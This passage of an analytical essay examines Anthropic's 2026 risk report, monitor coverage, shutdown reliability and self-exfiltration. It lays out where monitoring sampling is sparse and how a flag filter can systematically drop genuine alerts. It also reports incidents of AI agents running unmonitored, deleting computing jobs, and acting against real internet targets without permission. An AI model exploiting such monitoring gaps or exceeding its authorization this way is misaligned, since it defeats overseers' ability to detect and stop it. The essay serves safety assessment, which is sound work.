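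Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue internal deployment. A model could also hold back effort on safety research, sabotage that research, plant weaknesses in code or training data to help later models, or interfere with other AI companies or governments. An emergency shutdown matters most for self-exfiltration and rogue deployment, because both involve copies of the model running without supervision.

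### One grade for all mitigation

Anthropic breaks risk into probability, expected harm and the fraction of harm left unmitigated, but it first sorts misalignment into kinds. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in particular situations. Anthropic gives each kind one verbal grade for how likely or harmful it is, and another for how likely Anthropic is to mitigate the harm.

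| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Chance that the harm is mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Anthropic is right to grade mitigation lower when the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, because a safeguard's average success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform against the worst model.

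Shutdown does not appear in any of the report's eight main claims. Anthropic divides Claim 5 into four parts by type of threat, so shutdown presumably shares a grade with filters, code review and everything else that limits harm. An assessor who trusted the filters but doubted the shutdown would have no separate figure to adjust. The grade is also hard to convert into a number. If "likely" could mean anything from 60% to 90%, the unmitigated fraction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4.

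Anthropic's argument is most detailed for reversible threats from models that its own staff use. It has four steps. A model trying to cause serious harm would have to make several attempts, many of them would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then limit the harm. The first three steps are about detection, while the last requires staff to decide to act, stop every copy and keep the copies stopped. With the probabilities assumed for the coding agent (0.8, 0.9 and 0.95), that last step alone would fail almost a third of the time.

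The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that catching one attempt would be enough, because dangerous misalignment might look like the misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If it did, staff could see a dangerous attempt and treat it as routine, much as OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

Most of the safeguards Anthropic names are always on. Under "blocking interventions", it lists security for model weights, sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block dangerous actions. Emergency response gets less space, and the "Response to incidents" section in Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview takes up less than a page. As noted earlier, Guidelight found no mention in the August report of restricting a model's deployment.

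The August report does give times for one response. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused reading of the report, Mythos Preview was reachable for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. More than 99% of that time therefore passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. The incident is good evidence that Anthropic can cancel a key quickly, but weaker evidence that it can stop an AI agent, which may have copies and programs running in several places.

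### What the monitors read

Because so much of the argument depends on detection, the coverage of Anthropic's monitors matters more than the speed of its shutdown. Anthropic uses two AI monitors to review records of its staff's past use of Claude. One reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning, while the other also reads the prompt. Both cover some traffic much more thoroughly than the rest.

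The table uses the coverage rates that ai.rud.is compiled from the report. The last column shows how many dangerous actions a model would have to take for a monitor to have a 95% chance of reading at least one, assuming Anthropic samples at random.

| Traffic | Share monitored | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent harnesses | All | 1 |
| Tool calls that could have an impact, from common coding harnesses | 25% | 11 |
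| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

The argument that repeated attempts would expose a model is therefore convincing for common coding tools but very weak for the traffic that Anthropic hardly samples. A model can benefit from low sampling rates without knowing them, since its task may happen to put it on the less monitored traffic. Anthropic also concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

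A monitor that reads a dangerous action still has to flag it, and the flag has to reach a person. Anthropic filters the flags before staff see them, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. But in two of its tests, the filter also discarded most of the genuine flags, according to thezvi. If a monitor flagged 80% of the dangerous actions it read and the filter kept 45% of those flags, 36% of the actions would reach a person. The researchers who do the final review look at about 50 agent records a week, up from the roughly 30 weekly summaries in an earlier account.

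Some filtering is unavoidable, because staff who receive 185 times as many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. Discarding some real flags at random would do limited damage, since a model that kept misbehaving would eventually produce a flag that got through. The danger, as thezvi points out, is that the losses follow a pattern. A filter that always discards flags for one kind of behaviour will miss that behaviour however often the model repeats it.

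Anthropic had a METR staff member spend three weeks in February and March looking for ways around this system's monitoring. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. thezvi came to see this as bad news, because it means the known weaknesses were worse. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring but leaves out the details, which seems reasonable. The test provides evidence about detection, but not about whether staff would order a shutdown or whether the shutdown would work.

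Anthropic's experience after the report also counts against the claim that it would notice. thezvi had already objected that the company missed three break-ins among the 141,006 evaluation runs until events at OpenAI prompted a search. That search, in July, missed the set of records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found the incident only in August, while collecting records for METR, and disclosed it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

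Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, which makes it less likely that others remain undiscovered. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so a shutdown would have come too late to affect it.

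### Rogue agents inside Anthropic

Claim 5.3 covers irreversible threats from Anthropic's internal use of its models, where a late response helps least. Anthropic concludes that it would probably mitigate these threats too. It spends about two pages on them, compared with about six on the reversible threats. According to thezvi, Anthropic narrows the irreversible threats to rogue internal deployment and self-exfiltration, then says it would detect and mitigate both.

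thezvi finds this more convincing for rogue internal deployment. Anthropic defines the threat as something so extensive that staff would probably notice it, though he adds that the "catch is obvious". A small deployment that fell short of the definition could go unnoticed and still do harm.

An incident in the same report shows how agents can run without anyone's knowledge. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, which weren't monitored either and ran without the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many computing jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because the jobs had disappeared.

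Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. The incident doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of a rogue deployment, since an employee had started the first agent and nothing suggests that the others were hiding. However, the incident does show that several agents could run on sensitive machines until the damage revealed them. A deployment trying to stay hidden would presumably avoid deleting anything so noticeable.

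According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from running without permission checks. The monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines. The new controls make a repeat less likely, but they don't make a shutdown any faster if agents run without permission checks some other way.

### Self-exfiltration

thezvi objects most strongly to the claim that Anthropic would mitigate the harm after a model had copied itself elsewhere. He isn't convinced that the company can reliably stop future self-exfiltration, and he rejects its argument about what would happen next as "very hand-wavy". If Model 2 escaped, he sees no reason to presume that the result wouldn't be quite bad. He also suspects that the high bar for catastrophic harm is doing some of the work, because an escape that fell short of a catastrophe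 wouldn't count against the claim.

thezvi is right on this point. Anthropic's own shutdown can't reach escaped copies of a model, so the claim needs evidence that someone else could find and stop them.

Anthropic makes a better case that it can prevent an escape. It lists ten controls on its model weights, including limits on how much data can leave its network and a rule that two people must approve access. These controls make an escape less likely, so they should count in estimates of the probability of occurrence. However, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, and it explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. An AI agent working inside the company has some of the advantages of an insider, so Anthropic would need separate evidence that the controls work against its own models.

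Anthropic relies even more openly on a future response when it discusses models that plant weaknesses in code to help later models. It writes, "we nonetheless believe that such mitigation should be possible", and says it would invest the necessary resources if required. thezvi asks Anthropic to specify when mitigation would be required and what it would involve, and to commit to it in advance. His request is reasonable. Months might pass before a later model uses the planted code, so Anthropic could have time to develop a response, but it would have to discover the code first.

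### What happens if Claim 1 is wrong

Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to defeat oversight without leaving signs. The evidence is that models did badly in evaluations of their ability to reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to hide them in an evaluation.

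Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It also lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic also concedes that models may understand how it oversees them better than its researchers think.

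Claim 1 is therefore a common cause of failure for the argument itself. If it is false, dangerous behaviour is more likely and staff are also less likely to catch it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Claim 1 is true. If it is true, the probability of dangerous misalignment is 1% and the unmitigated fraction is 0.2. If it is false, the figures are 5% and 0.9. Counting a catastrophe as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is:

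(0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.0063

Averaging each factor before multiplying would give 0.0038, which is 40% too low. More than 70% of the correct figure comes from the one-in-ten chance that Claim 1 is false. These numbers are invented, but the error would arise whenever one doubtful assumption supports both a low probability and a high chance of mitigation. In that case, the credit given to an emergency shutdown should depend mainly on how well it would work if the assumption were wrong.

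### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk rating has risen gradually. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". The pilot already covered self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment, and both an internal team and METR reviewed it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating. In April it described the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and in August it raised its rating to "low".

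The argument also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February called the threat "sabotage" and began its case for low risk with what earlier models and training methods would lead people to expect. The August case begins with covert capabilities. This makes the reliance on oversight easier to see, which is an improvement even for a reader who doubts the claim.

Anthropic attributes the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, especially those in UK AISI's tests. According to ai.rud.is, UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the records when it published its report.

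Anthropic still thinks its arguments probably support "very low" and presents the increase as a precaution. thezvi strongly disagrees, partly because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so the overall rating should be at least "low" even without a precaution. He is inclined to choose "medium", though he notes that nobody has strictly defined these grades.

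Raising the rating was sensible, but if Anthropic can raise it without changing any of the claims that support it, outsiders can't tell what evidence would change it again. Anthropic could make the rating easier to test by identifying which claim the incidents weakened. The incidents seem most relevant to the expected harm from known misalignment and to the chance of detection. A lower chance of detection would also mean counting shutdown as a smaller reduction in risk.

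Contractors used models without the biological-weapons filters for eleven months, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic also acknowledged in the report an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed two sections of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected the conclusions.

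A review on those terms can find faults in an argument, but METR would need drill records, system logs or the chance to run a test to establish whether a shutdown works. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's verdict on the risk report as questioning its methodology while affirming that the risk is low. These views are compatible, because a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. But together they give an assessor little reason to accept any particular estimate of how much emergency response contributes to the low risk.

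METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's review of the February report had found the case for "very low" risk inadequate. Although neither finding is about shutdown, they show that a reviewer can accept a developer's overall rating and still disagree about whether a warning has been triggered, which is the judgement that starts an emergency response.

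Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and published the review in the report. thezvi notes that Claude raised one of the concerns he has about the evidence. Claude's comments may be useful, but a review by one of the company's models can't count as independent evidence that staff could stop those models.

### Anthropic's later changes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's response to the summer's incidents. Anthropic blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

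According to Exame's *Anthropic reforça segurança após Claude acessar sistemas sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic built a classifier that detects in real time when a model is trying to get out of a test environment or has unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is closer to a real emergency measure than most of the safeguards in the risk report. It also removes a step from the shutdown chain, because nobody has to decide whether to stop the model. In the coding-agent example, making that decision certain would raise the chain's chance of success from 41% to 51%.

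The classifier both blocks dangerous actions and ends tasks, so Anthropic would have to avoid counting the same detection twice. It would also have to show that ending the task stops anything the model has started elsewhere.

Anthropic now has unreleased models try to break out of its own test environments. In the internal evaluations it reviewed, models exploited some configuration errors but none reached an outside system. These tests are more informative than inspecting the settings, although a model that fails to escape on request may not be trying as hard as it would to complete a task. The company also requires outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to continuously monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network activity. This could help detect incidents sooner in external testing, where Anthropic's own incidents occurred. Planting test incidents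 and recording when each one started and was detected would show how much sooner.

### OpenAI and the decision to continue training

On 28 September 2026, eight days after an incident that led it to stop a training run, OpenAI published a proposal on safety cases for frontier AI training. A decision to continue training differs from most of the decisions that Anthropic's risk report informs. No customers depend on an unfinished model, so stopping is less disruptive. But the model keeps changing, so evidence about last week's version may not apply to this week's.

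A safety assessment could give more credit to the ability to stop in training than in a commercial service, because the developer controls the machines, can choose when to pause and can test the command repeatedly. OpenAI has also used this ability several times since July. At least for training and evaluation, those decisions are better evidence than Anthropic's general claim that it would probably mitigate harm, though they don't establish a success rate.

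A safety case that counted the ability to stop as risk reduction would also need to cover what happens after a stop. In July, agents were back on the public internet within about a day of OpenAI resuming its cyber evaluations. The interruption had worked, but the conditions for resuming were too weak. Before restarting a run, OpenAI would need to show that the original route was closed, that the same kind of agent couldn't find another one, and that the monitors would raise an alarm if it did. Anthropic's new tests, in which models try to escape, would be a suitable way to check.

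The safety case would also have to cover saved versions of the model and any agents using them, because halting a training run only stops the model from learning.

### Three positions on credit

One position is that an emergency measure deserves no credit until the developer has demonstrated it. thezvi comes closest to this when he asks for better arguments before accepting that Anthropic could limit the harm from self-exfiltration. The nuclear regulator's criteria for manual actions similarly require a plant to show that a crew can complete the action in time. This position discourages reliance on untested plans and gives developers a reason to hold drills.

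This position also treats a well-designed but untested power switch as if it didn't exist. That overstates the risk and could mislead someone choosing between two systems if only one has the switch. The position also needs to define "demonstrated", since one successful drill shows that a shutdown is feasible but not that it is reliable.

Partial credit avoids this all-or-nothing choice, and Anthropic's grades of "likely" and "somewhat likely" are a form of it. But it is hard to decide how much credit to give. If the company with the coding agent claims an 80% reduction and the assessor cuts it to 40% to be safe, the 40% looks more moderate but has no more evidence behind it than the 80% did.

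The assessor could base the discount on test results instead. In the earlier example, staff stopped 12 of 20 planted incidents within six hours, so the best estimate of their success rate is 60%, with a 95% lower bound of about 39%. For harms that take longer than six hours, the assessor could apply a 39% discount, which would leave a risk of 6.1 in 1,000, and raise the discount as the company completed more tests. This method still assumes that real incidents resemble the planted ones and that a successful shutdown prevents all the harm. It can't be used for an escaped model, because nobody can safely stage a realistic escape onto other people's computers.

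The most generous position is to credit a developer's general ability to respond, even without a specific plan. Anthropic relies on this when it argues that it could find a way to deal with planted code if it had to. The idea has some merit because no plan covers everything and skilled staff do improvise, as Hugging Face's did when commercial models refused to help analyse the attack. Anthropic's 90-minute response to the stolen key suggests that it can act quickly once it knows about a problem.

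A general ability to respond is a poor basis for a separate risk reduction, though. A developer can claim it for any threat, so the claim doesn't distinguish a threat that takes months from one that takes an hour. At most, this ability could support a modest reduction for slow harms that the developer is very likely to notice, provided the starting estimate doesn't already account for it.

### Using an emergency plan to justify going ahead

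The choice between these positions can change a deployment decision. Suppose the company with the coding agent won't deploy it unless the risk is below 5 in 1,000. Its claimed figure of 2 in 1,000 would allow deployment. If 30% of the harm comes before the shutdown and the chain works 41% of the time, the true figure is 7.1 in 1,000, and the company should not deploy the agent.

The plan could even increase the risk. Suppose the company feels safe enough to give the agent wider permissions, which double the starting risk from 10 to 20 in 1,000. The claimed 80% reduction would lower this to 4 in 1,000, still below the limit. With the actual 29% reduction, the risk would be 14.2 in 1,000, which is higher than it was with the original permissions and no shutdown plan.

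It is harder to show that this has happened at a real company. Axios reported that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly even as it raised its risk rating, but the report doesn't show that emergency plans influenced that decision. Anthropic has also used its controls to be more careful, first deploying Model 2 internally on a limited scale where controls were better, and delaying the general release of Mythos.

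Critics have reason to worry about how much discretion Anthropic has kept for itself. thezvi relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, who objects to the changed pause pledge and argues that a separate compliance framework Anthropic created has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with his own list of costly safety decisions, including the delay to Mythos. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic is willing to hold back a model, but they don't bind it to do so again. In his commentary on the August report, thezvi also predicts that if a model technically crossed a risk threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading lab would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event.

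An assessor can check for this problem by calculating the risk with and without the reduction attributed to emergency measures. If the agent is acceptable either way, an error in that reduction does little damage. If it is acceptable only with the reduction, deployment depends on the shutdown working and should wait until the shutdown has passed tests that justify the reduction.
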